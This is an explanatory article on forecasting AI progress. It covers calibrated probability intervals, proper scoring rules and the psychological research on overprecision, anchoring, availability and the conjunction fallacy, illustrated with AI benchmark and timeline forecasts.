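# Forecasting AI progress with calibrated uncertainty: wide probability intervals and the psychology of overconfidence

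## What a probability interval is and how it is scored

A probability interval is a range of values that has a stated chance, such as 90%, of containing the true value. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use intervals for unknown quantities such as the best score on a test at the end of next year, the revenue of the leading companies, or the year in which machines will be able to do most human work. Since the early 2010s, writers have urged forecasters to make these intervals wide, mainly because psychology experiments have shown that people's 90% intervals miss the true value far more than 10% of the time. But a wide interval is easy to produce and can be worthless, so the advice makes sense only alongside a way to tell good intervals from bad ones.

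### Three kinds of question about AI

Some forecasting questions are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which ran on a public forecasting platform, forecasters predicted the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by December 31, 2025. They also predicted real-world quantities, such as the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by that date. About half of the survey was about benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the rest covered matters such as revenue, cyberattacks and public perception. Benchmark and revenue questions have a known resolution date, when someone can look up the answer and settle the question.

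In an arrival-date forecast, the ability is fixed and the year is unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has an example of each form, both using the same measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by the hours a human expert would need for them. In the spring of 2026, the institute's respondents forecast the longest tasks that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among the public. They also forecast the year in which a model would reach eight hours, and the medians were 2030, 2028 and 2037. The superforecasters and the public were half an hour apart on the first question but nine years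 apart on the second, probably because small disagreements about the speed of progress add up over time.

The broadest arrival questions concern the year in which AI will match people at nearly everything. A probability distribution over such a date is called an AI timeline. The answer may not come for decades, if ever. A forecaster who puts more than a 5% chance on "never" cannot give a finite upper end for a standard 90% interval. Forecasters can get around this by splitting the timeline into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will have reached that level by the end of 2030.

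### Calibration and sharpness

A percentile is the value below which a forecaster places a given share of the probability. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so a forecaster who gives 20 to 35 for a benchmark score sees a 5% chance of a score under 20 and a 5% chance of one over 35. The hit rate is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals have a hit rate near 90%, and it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain.

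A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and even ten forecasts provide little evidence. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent 90% intervals, there is about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the actual outcome. A forecaster whose intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right. Calibration is even harder to judge on questions about AI because the outcomes tend to move together. In a year of fast progress, many benchmark scores come in high at once.

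A good hit rate also doesn't prove that a forecaster is useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome at random around that number. An "ideal" forecaster saw the state and centered the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and gave the same broad forecast every time, matching the long-run spread of outcomes. Both passed the standard check for calibration. Yet the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals would be about 3.3 units wide, compared with 4.7 for the climatological forecaster's, and only the ideal forecaster's would shift with the state of the weather.

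Suppose a forecaster gives 5 to 95 as the 90% interval for every AI benchmark score. If nine in ten scores land in that range, the forecaster is calibrated, but the intervals don't distinguish a new benchmark from a nearly solved one. An even easier way to get a hit rate of exactly 90% is to give nine intervals of 0 to 100 and one absurd interval that is sure to miss.

These forecasters lack sharpness, which is how narrow, and so how informative, a forecast is. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues set the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

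### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probabilistic forecast against what happened. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

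*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI models on 1,499 questions about politics, markets and other news. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored 0.134. About 29% of the questions came out "yes", so a forecaster who answered 29% to every question would have scored about 0.21.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the score to expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q, so reporting q gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. A penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because someone who believed 70% would expect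 a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Improper scoring rules can reward overconfidence. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with forecasts from five computer runs. The forecasts were overconfident, with actual errors about 1.55 times as large as the disagreement among the runs suggested. They then looked for the number by which to multiply the forecasts' spread to get the best average score. Under four proper rules, the best multiplier was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper rules that look reasonable at first sight, it was 0.05 or less. A forecaster graded by either improper rule would have scored best by shrinking forecasts that were already too narrow almost to a point.

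### Scoring an interval

The standard proper rule for ranges is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. In the lower-is-better form that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend for epidemics, it is:

score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside

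Here α is the chance left outside the interval. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20 points, and a truth inside the interval costs nothing beyond the width. Take two invented forecasters who each give a 90% interval for a benchmark score:

| Forecaster | 90% interval | Score if the truth is 30 | Score if the truth is 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to 35 | 15 | 15 + 20 × 18 = 375 |
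| B | 10 to 80 | 70 | 70 |

If the true value is 30, both intervals contain it and A scores better because A's interval is narrower. If the true value is 53, A misses by 18 points and receives a large penalty. A's interval is 55 points narrower than B's, but a miss of 2.75 points cancels that advantage. One question isn't enough to tell who is the better forecaster, since A may have been unlucky. Over many questions, the average score depends on how often A misses and by how much.

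An honest width gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit. The extra width always adds one point to the penalty, but the change removes 20 points if the truth lies beyond the new end. Raising the end therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the truth has more than a 5% chance of lying beyond it, so the best upper end is the forecaster's own 95th percentile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 5th percentile.

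For instance, if someone thinks every result from 0 to 100 is equally likely, their honest interval of 5 to 95 has an expected score of 95, made up of 90 for the width and an average of 5 for misses. Narrowing the interval to 20 to 80, which claims more knowledge than they have, raises the expected score to 140, and widening it to 0 to 100 to be safe raises it to 100.

The rule also penalizes forecasters whose overall hit rate is right but whose intervals are too wide or too narrow on particular questions. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of making 95% intervals for a simulated quantity whose uncertainty rose and fell. Over 100,000 forecasts each, all three had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. The method with intervals of constant width did worst, with an average score of 16.09 (lower is better). Another method had the narrowest intervals on average, but only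 because it gave a single point when the uncertainty was greatest, and it scored 10.64. The method whose intervals widened when the quantity was harder to predict scored best, at 9.55. Advice to give wide intervals is therefore incomplete, because a forecaster also has to know which questions need them.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) rescales the same rule for people who are practicing making intervals. The penalty for a 90% interval is one twentieth of its width, plus the distance by which it misses the truth, if it does. If the truth is 53, A would lose 18.75 points and B would lose 3.5, which are the earlier results divided by 20.

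Proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts differently when the outcome is far from what was predicted. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, whereas the interval score penalizes a miss according to its distance from the interval. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of hospital beds, one centered on 60 and the other on 80 and somewhat narrower, when the real number turns out to be 190. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the second does better on a weighted average of interval scores (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its ranges were closer to the truth. A hospital that planned by the second forecast would have had a smaller shortage of beds, and distance matters in the same way to anyone who has to build power plants based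 on an AI forecast. The interval score is also in the units of the quantity being forecast, so scores for a revenue question in billions of dollars and a benchmark question in percentage points need to be put on a common scale before they are averaged.

### Where the advice came from

Statisticians and meteorologists developed most of these methods. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applied the psychology of expert judgment to the question of when AI will arrive. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Anna Salamon published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They cited studies in which nearly everyone except weather forecasters was overconfident, and Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts often did little better than chance and worse than crude algorithms. They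 concluded that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive is probably wrong.

They still favored forecasting, since anyone who decides whether to fund AI safety work is already assuming some range of dates. They recommended replacing gut feeling with several rough estimates, based, for example, on hardware trends or on how long the field had already gone without success. They also warned against being 90% confident either that AI would come within ten years or that it would not come within the century.

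MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, written by Muehlhauser in 2013, argues for great uncertainty about when AI will arrive. Research on expertise suggests that people become good judges when they get feedback and conditions are stable, and a forecaster of the first human-level AI has neither. Muehlhauser cited a 1989 survey in which David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human champion. Of the 43 who answered, one named the right year, 1997, and 29 said later or never, although chess programs had improved steadily for two decades. People who extrapolated that trend came very close. Muehlhauser knew of no comparably regular measure for AI as a whole, so he advised that no one should be confident (70% was his threshold) that AI was less than 30 years away or more than 100. He admitted that he had not explained his reasoning for those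 bounds in detail.

Muehlhauser also wanted forecasters to reduce their ignorance, and he took most of his practical advice from Michael Horowitz and Tetlock. They recommended that forecasters state numerical probabilities, have them scored over long periods, compare them with group averages, and name in advance the signposts that would show which scenario is coming true. Muehlhauser added the common suggestion of breaking a hard question into parts and forecasting each one. He knew that signposts could mislead. In 1976, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a chess program of grandmaster strength would mean machine "ultra-intelligence" was very near.

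Scoring improves forecasters by giving them feedback, and Muehlhauser expected experts to do badly at predicting the arrival of AI because they lack that feedback. Forecasters do get feedback on questions about next year's benchmarks and revenues, but becoming well calibrated on those questions does not show that they can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

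## Overprecision: why intervals come out too narrow

Overprecision is too much certainty that one's belief is accurate, and psychologists see it when people's 90% intervals miss more than 10% of the time. People also use the word "overconfidence" for two other errors, which behave differently. Moore and Healy separated the three in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) because researchers had routinely assumed that all three had the same causes.

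### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has. A student who believes they got five answers right on a ten-question quiz, but got only three, has overestimated their score. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, like a student who expects the best score in the class when half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, a group of people might give 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile. If far fewer than 90% of the intervals contain the true value, the group is overprecise, even if everyone in it thinks they are bad at geography.

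Overestimation and overplacement depend on how hard the task is. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. In one experiment that Moore and Healy describe, the average participant saw only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Healy argue that people have a rough idea of how they did and an even rougher idea of how others did, so they shift both guesses toward the score they expected beforehand, and shift the guess about others more. Someone who expected 5 out of 10 but got 9 might guess 8 for themselves and 7 for everyone else. If the quiz was just as easy for the others, this person has underestimated their own score and ranked themselves too high.

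Overprecision is more persistent than overestimation or overplacement. In the studies Moore and Healy reviewed, changing the question format made it larger or smaller but did not turn it into underprecision. People can be too sure that they did badly as well as too sure that they did well, and a forecast of slow AI progress can be as overprecise as a forecast of fast progress.

Intervals let researchers study overprecision separately from overestimation. Most experiments on overestimation used questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and asked people how likely they were to have chosen correctly. Someone who gives too high a number is both overestimating their performance and overstating their certainty, so the experimenter can't tell the two apart.

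### The interval experiments

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the best-known early experiments. As *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes their method, they explained to people in detail how to state points on a probability distribution. A participant would give a lower quartile, which the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper quartile, which it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Those two numbers make a 50% interval, and more extreme percentiles make wider ones. Moore and Healy cite this work and two later studies for the finding that 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Alpert and Raiffa were exasperated enough to beg their participants, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is another name for a percentile.)

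If a person's errors follow a bell curve, 90% intervals that contain the truth only half the time are about 41% as wide as they should be. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman similarly estimated in 2004 that some of their participants' intervals were only 40% as wide as good calibration required.

Soll and Klayman also showed that the result depends on how the experimenter asks for the interval. Some participants gave a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave each end separately, naming a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. The two requests are equivalent, because a 10% chance beyond each end leaves 80% in between. Yet the single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time, while the ranges built from separate ends contained it 57% of the time. According to *Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy*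 (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they must consider each end separately.

People give intervals of much the same width whatever level of confidence the experimenter requests. The usual reference for this finding is Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*. In one comparison of confidence levels, 99% intervals were not detectably wider than 75% intervals, though they should be more than twice as wide for someone whose beliefs follow a bell curve.

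*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* recounts a study in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for 90% intervals on quantities such as the population of Spain, and then asked how often those intervals would contain the true value. The answers were far below 90%, for example around 50%. So people who give narrow intervals don't necessarily feel 90% sure of them. Part of the problem seems to be that people have trouble turning a feeling of uncertainty into a range.

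Random variation in interval width could also cause some overprecision. Suppose someone's 90% intervals are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. With bell-curve errors, the narrow ones will contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an overall hit rate of 79%. The wide intervals can't make up for the narrow ones, because a hit rate can't go above 100%. Soll and Klayman found that this variation contributes to overprecision, but that the main cause is a systematic tendency to set intervals too narrow. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) likewise reports that students, professional traders and investment bankers were more overconfident than imperfect knowledge and random error could explain.

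### What expertise improves

AI forecasts often come from people who work on AI, so it matters whether experts know the limits of their knowledge. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested this in another field with 43 IT professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% intervals for the same 40 quantities, 20 about the IT industry and 20 about the university. Each group was therefore expert on one set of questions and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not be mistaken for an effect of expertise. The instructions told participants to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the true value.

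For half of the questions, the answers were percentages, such as the share of Americans who went online every day. On these, the experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth than the novices' intervals did, which by itself would have raised the experts' hit rate. But their intervals were also narrower, which lowered it. Their hit rate was 44%, compared with 41% for the novices, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

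The other half asked for quantities such as IBM's revenue or the number of undergraduates. The experts again had better midpoints but did not give narrower intervals, and their intervals contained the right answer somewhat more often, 43% of the time against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that the size of the numbers was responsible. The average right answer was over 27 billion for the IT questions and about 12,000 for the university ones, and students who knew little about the industry may have struggled to make their intervals wide enough for such large values.

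In a second experiment, 136 other students looked at the percentage questions and guessed how the experts and novices had done. They correctly expected experts to give narrower and better-centered intervals, but they thought those intervals would contain the truth 75% of the time, when the real figure was 44%. Their guess for novices, 48%, was much more accurate. People who consult experts may therefore trust their ranges too much, even when they judge the experts' knowledge correctly.

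Experts' intervals can be better than novices' even when both contain the true value equally often. Suppose every error an expert makes is 30% smaller than a novice's, and every interval is 30% narrower. The two hit rates will be identical, but the expert's interval score (width plus a penalty for misses, where lower is better) will be 30% lower. For an AI forecast, this suggests taking an expert's central estimate seriously but treating the stated range as too narrow until the expert's record shows otherwise.

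This comparison calls for caution because McKenzie and colleagues asked about facts that someone could have looked up, and their experts did not make such estimates for a living. Studies closer to real forecasting have given mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues describe one in which experts and well-informed amateurs predicted exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The experts made better point predictions, but both groups' 90% intervals contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time. In another study, professional auditors gave 98% intervals for account balances that contained the true value 93% of the time, which is far better than usual. The auditors had first received detailed training in probability, so it is hard to know how much their auditing experience helped.

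Feedback may help explain why knowledge improves the midpoints of intervals more than their hit rate. McKenzie and colleagues draw on Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster's point that anyone can see at once whether an interval is narrow, but may need years to find out whether it contains the truth. Experts therefore get quick approval for being specific, while evidence that they were wrong is slow and scattered. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such practice in life.

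### Small samples and neglected possibilities

Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson proposed in 2007 that people act as naive statisticians. To make an interval, people recall a few similar cases and treat the spread of those cases as the spread of all possibilities. This leads to overprecision even if they remember the cases accurately and report them honestly.

A forecaster who wants an interval for how much the best score on some benchmark will rise next year might recall four earlier yearly rises and use the smallest and largest as the ends. If next year's rise comes from the same distribution as those four, each of the five is equally likely to be the largest, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. Next year's rise therefore has a one in five chance of landing above the interval and a one in five chance of landing below it, so the interval will miss 40% of the time.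 With n remembered cases, the chance of a hit is (n − 1)/(n + 1). Reaching 90% takes 19 cases, and few AI benchmarks last close to 19 years.

The same idea helps explain why the form of the question matters. If someone else names a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer, the forecaster can use the share of remembered cases that fall inside it. With few cases, that share will often be wrong, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. A range that the forecaster builds from those cases, however, is nearly always too narrow.

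Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, theorizes that people are overprecise because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong. A forecaster of AI revenue might think hard about prices and demand but overlook lawsuits, chip shortages, a change in accounting rules and much else. If ten independent surprises each have a 3% chance of pushing the result outside the interval, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them will, whereas a 90% interval should miss only 10% of the time.

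The two accounts overlap, since a forecaster who remembers only a few past cases will also have seen only a few kinds of surprise. They differ in what should help, because more past cases would correct a small sample but would not prepare a forecaster for a possibility that has never occurred.

### Failing to allow for one's own ignorance

Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, tested a simpler theory, that people think the world is more regular than it is. They asked people about chance events with known probabilities, including where balls would land in a Galton board, in which each ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of several bins. People's distributions were too wide, whereas the theory predicts that they would expect the balls to land closer together than they do.

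*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) shows how this finding can be consistent with overprecision, although it looks like the opposite. A good interval has to allow for both the variation in outcomes (aleatory uncertainty) and people's imperfect knowledge of how those outcomes are distributed (epistemic uncertainty). Participants in the Galton board study spread their probabilities more widely than the balls were spread, but they often put the center in the wrong place, and their distributions were not wide enough to make up for that.

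Suppose that a quantity varies around its average with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10, and that a forecaster's estimate of the average is off by a typical 10. The combined standard deviation is the square root of 10² + 10², or about 14. If the forecaster gives a 90% interval that allows only for the variation around the average, it will contain the outcome about 76% of the time. Someone who forecasts AI progress by extrapolating a trend makes this mistake if their interval covers the usual scatter around the line but not the chance that the line is wrong.

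Soll and colleagues tested whether people make the adjustment. In their first experiment, 594 people recruited online answered questions such as how long a randomly chosen worker in a certain city takes to commute. They assigned relative chances to preset ranges and earned a bonus under a proper scoring rule. On average, their distributions were about as wide as the real ones, or slightly narrower. But to be well calibrated they needed much wider distributions, because they were often wrong about which ranges were the most common. Averaged across groupings of the ranges they thought most likely, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

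More information did not change how widely people spread their probabilities. Some participants learned the true median, such as the middle household income in the city. This made them more accurate, which justified narrower distributions, but they and the other participants gave distributions of almost the same width. In a second experiment, Soll and colleagues told people the most common range for three questions and then openly withheld it for the next three, but this had no measurable effect on the width of their distributions.

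The third experiment came closest to isolating the error. One group of participants picked which of five ranges they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. Another group estimated the share of cases in the most common range, whichever range that was. The first group should have given lower numbers, because they might have picked the wrong range. Yet the averages were nearly the same:

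| What people estimated | Average estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the most common range, whichever it is | 42% | 41% |
| Chance that a case falls in the range they picked | 41% | 28% |

People with little confidence in their choice gave it a lower chance, as they should have. Those with high confidence gave a chance well above the other group's estimate for the most common range, even though no range can hold more cases than the most common one. Soll and colleagues conclude that people seem to average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. Only participants who were "not at all confident" in their choice were well calibrated. Alpert and Raiffa had urged people to admit what they didn't know, but participants in this study knew they were ignorant and didn't know how to allow for it.

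### The preference for informative answers

People may also narrow their intervals on purpose, or at least out of a sensible habit. Yaniv and Foster found that people value intervals for being informative as well as correct. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with two estimates of a house price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide estimate is correct, but many people would still prefer the narrow one.

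The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that people who give overly narrow intervals are not necessarily irrational. In their view, an answer given under uncertainty is normally a guess, and a good guess balances the chance of being right against the number of alternatives it rules out. If the possible answers for the population of the United Kingdom are ten bands of 10 million each, "60 to 80 million" rules out eight of them and "50 to 100 million" only five. People therefore have a reason to narrow the range, even though a narrower range is less likely to contain the true value. In Dorst and Mandelkern's simulations, agents with perfectly calibrated beliefs still gave overprecise intervals once they gave moderate weight to being informative.

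The account fits the strange results from the interval experiments well. If people treat a request for a 75% or a 99% interval as an ordinary request for a guess, they will give about the same range for both. When an experimenter then asks how many of their ranges are right, they admit their doubts, because "six out of ten" is as specific as "nine out of ten". When someone has to give the two ends separately, a lower end of 50 million is as specific as one of 60 million, so the pressure toward a narrow range disappears.

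Dorst and Mandelkern add that giving narrow ranges is a good habit in everyday life. By some estimates, people would have to make their intuitive ranges between 5 and 17 times as wide to be right 90% of the time. A dinner guest who did this might promise to arrive between 5 and 8 o'clock, which would be honest but too vague to help the cook plan the meal.

However, a request for a 90% interval sets how often the answer may be wrong, so there is nothing to trade off, and the best answer is the narrowest range that meets that condition. Someone who gives a 50% interval has answered a different question. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people misunderstand what the experimenter wants, but defend the misunderstanding as natural. That may show that the participants weren't foolish, but it doesn't make their intervals safe to use. If someone forecasting AI progress writes "90%" and means "my best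 guess at a useful range", a reader who plans around the number will be surprised far too often.

Dorst has also noted that most interval experiments gave people no good reason to be calibrated. A proper scoring rule would give them one, but experiments by Soll and colleagues are some evidence that better incentives would not be enough. Their participants earned more, on average, by reporting their true beliefs. They also assigned chances to ranges someone else had chosen, so they could not narrow an interval to make an answer more informative. They were still overprecise. The bonuses were small, averaging 55 cents in the first experiment, but the result suggests that wanting to be informative explains only part of the problem and that people also misjudge how wrong they are likely to be.

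*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) makes a broader objection to calibration tests. Rational people will not always be calibrated on a particular set of questions, so researchers should first work out what deviations to expect from a rational person and then compare real people with that. Dorst develops the argument for questions with two possible answers and suggests that it also applies to intervals. This is a fair warning against inferring irrationality from a low hit rate, but the hit rate still matters to someone deciding how far to rely on a forecast, whatever caused the misses.

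### Carlini's survey of AI forecasts

Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his personal website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, including the value of the leading companies and the damage from AI-caused disasters. Many of the questions asked for a 90% interval. Carlini (2025) analyzed the answers in February 2025, before any of the outcomes were known, and found that the readers were overconfident.

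The clearest case was a question that asked readers for a range for the percentage of other programming contest participants that the best publicly available AI system would beat. They could have answered "0 to 100" and been certain to be right. Instead, many gave narrow ranges in different parts of the scale, and Carlini pointed out that at most half of them could be right whatever the result.

Some forecasts can be shown to be wrong before the outcome is known. If four hypothetical readers answered 10 to 30, 20 to 50, 60 to 80 and 90 to 100, at least half of them would have to be wrong. A result of 25 would fall inside two of the intervals, and no number falls inside more than two. For any set of forecasts of one quantity, the highest possible hit rate is the largest share of intervals that contain the same value.

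One question can't prove that the readers are badly calibrated in general, because people who miss only 10% of the time overall might happen to miss together on the same question. But in such a group, half or more could miss on at most a fifth of the questions, since otherwise their misses would average more than 10%. Carlini described the overconfidence as consistent across all the questions, which makes a coincidence less likely, although the explicit limit of one half was for the contest question.

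Some readers were sure that AI would transform everything and others that it would amount to very little. Carlini thought both groups were too certain. On the contest question, a few gave upper bounds below 50%, even though OpenAI's o1 model could probably already beat half the field in some contests when the survey opened. Carlini guessed that people who had last tried a chatbot in early 2023 were still basing their forecasts on that experience, which is a very small and outdated sample. At least a few readers put the value of the leading AI companies between $300 billion and $500 billion with 90% confidence. Another reader gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion, which is much more likely to contain the answer but much less useful to an investor.

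The respondents were volunteers from one writer's audience, so the survey can't show how overprecise AI forecasters are in general. Carlini scored none of the answers in the February 2025 analysis, but suggested that some questions might be ready to settle in 2026. Carlini does not appear to have published any scores since, so the readers' hit rate is still unknown.

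## Heuristics and biases in judgments about AI progress

Overprecision makes an interval too narrow, but a forecaster can also put the whole interval in the wrong place. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, an influential account of how this happens, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics. These mental shortcuts usually work well but sometimes cause errors in a predictable direction, which psychologists call biases. Similarly, people take a blurred object to be far away, which is usually right but makes them overestimate distances on a hazy day.

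In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied research on heuristics and biases to threats such as engineered viruses and advanced AI. He had to rely on general psychology because there was no experimental literature on how people think about human extinction. Similarly, the laboratory evidence for the biases that people blame for bad AI forecasts is strong, but the evidence that they affect those forecasts is mostly anecdotal.

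### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman named availability. In one experiment, people heard a list of well-known men and women and then said which sex had more names on it. The men were more famous on some lists and the women on others, and each group wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. In another, people guessed how many different committees of a given size they could form from ten people. The median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both sizes, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. People guessed higher for committees of two because small committees are much easier to picture.

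When people think about AI, they probably first recall their own conversations with it. If they last used a chatbot a year ago and watched it fail at arithmetic, that failure will be more vivid than a benchmark result they have only read about. Yudkowsky describes a similar pattern, citing a 1962 study which found that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as a limit on how bad floods could get. A forecaster who thinks the best model they have used is close to the limit of what AI can do will set the upper end of an interval too low.

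Carlini guessed that some survey respondents gave low forecasts because they were still picturing the chatbots of early 2023. A survey linking the use of old models to low forecasts would not prove this, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to try new models. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to spend an hour with either an old model or a current one, then compare their forecasts.

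### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to start from some number and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

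The anchor can also be a number that people work out for themselves. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median estimate was 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, but by far too little, since the answer is 40,320.

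Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring was also one reason for narrow intervals, because people start from a best estimate and don't move far enough from it in either direction. They tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. One group chose values that they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of falling beyond. It fell beyond them 24% of the time, so this group was much too confident. A second group saw the first group's median answers and estimated the chances themselves. They gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, which made them slightly underconfident.

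The natural anchor for a benchmark forecast is this year's score. A forecaster who starts from 20% might add points until the total sounds implausible, and stop at 35%. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) describes a forecast that may have gone wrong this way in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

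Todd's own explanation is different. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often set forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That could be anchoring on the old trend, but a sensible forecaster who thought both trends were about equally likely to continue would do the same. Either way, someone who takes both trends seriously needs an interval that includes both, because a narrow one around the midpoint could miss the outcome whichever trend continues.

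To show that anchoring distorts AI forecasts, an experimenter would have to give forecasters different uninformative numbers, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, and check whether their forecasts moved toward those numbers.

### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about a woman named Linda by probability. The students read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of these students, 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They argue that people judge probability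 by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

Yudkowsky recounts another experiment, in which the error can't be explained by students taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. The experimenters offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't come up unless the shorter one does too. Yet 65% of the students chose the longer sequence, probably because it looked more like the output of a mostly green die.

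Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so the first group could not have read theirs as "a suspension but no invasion". The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario more believable even though the added event made it less likely.

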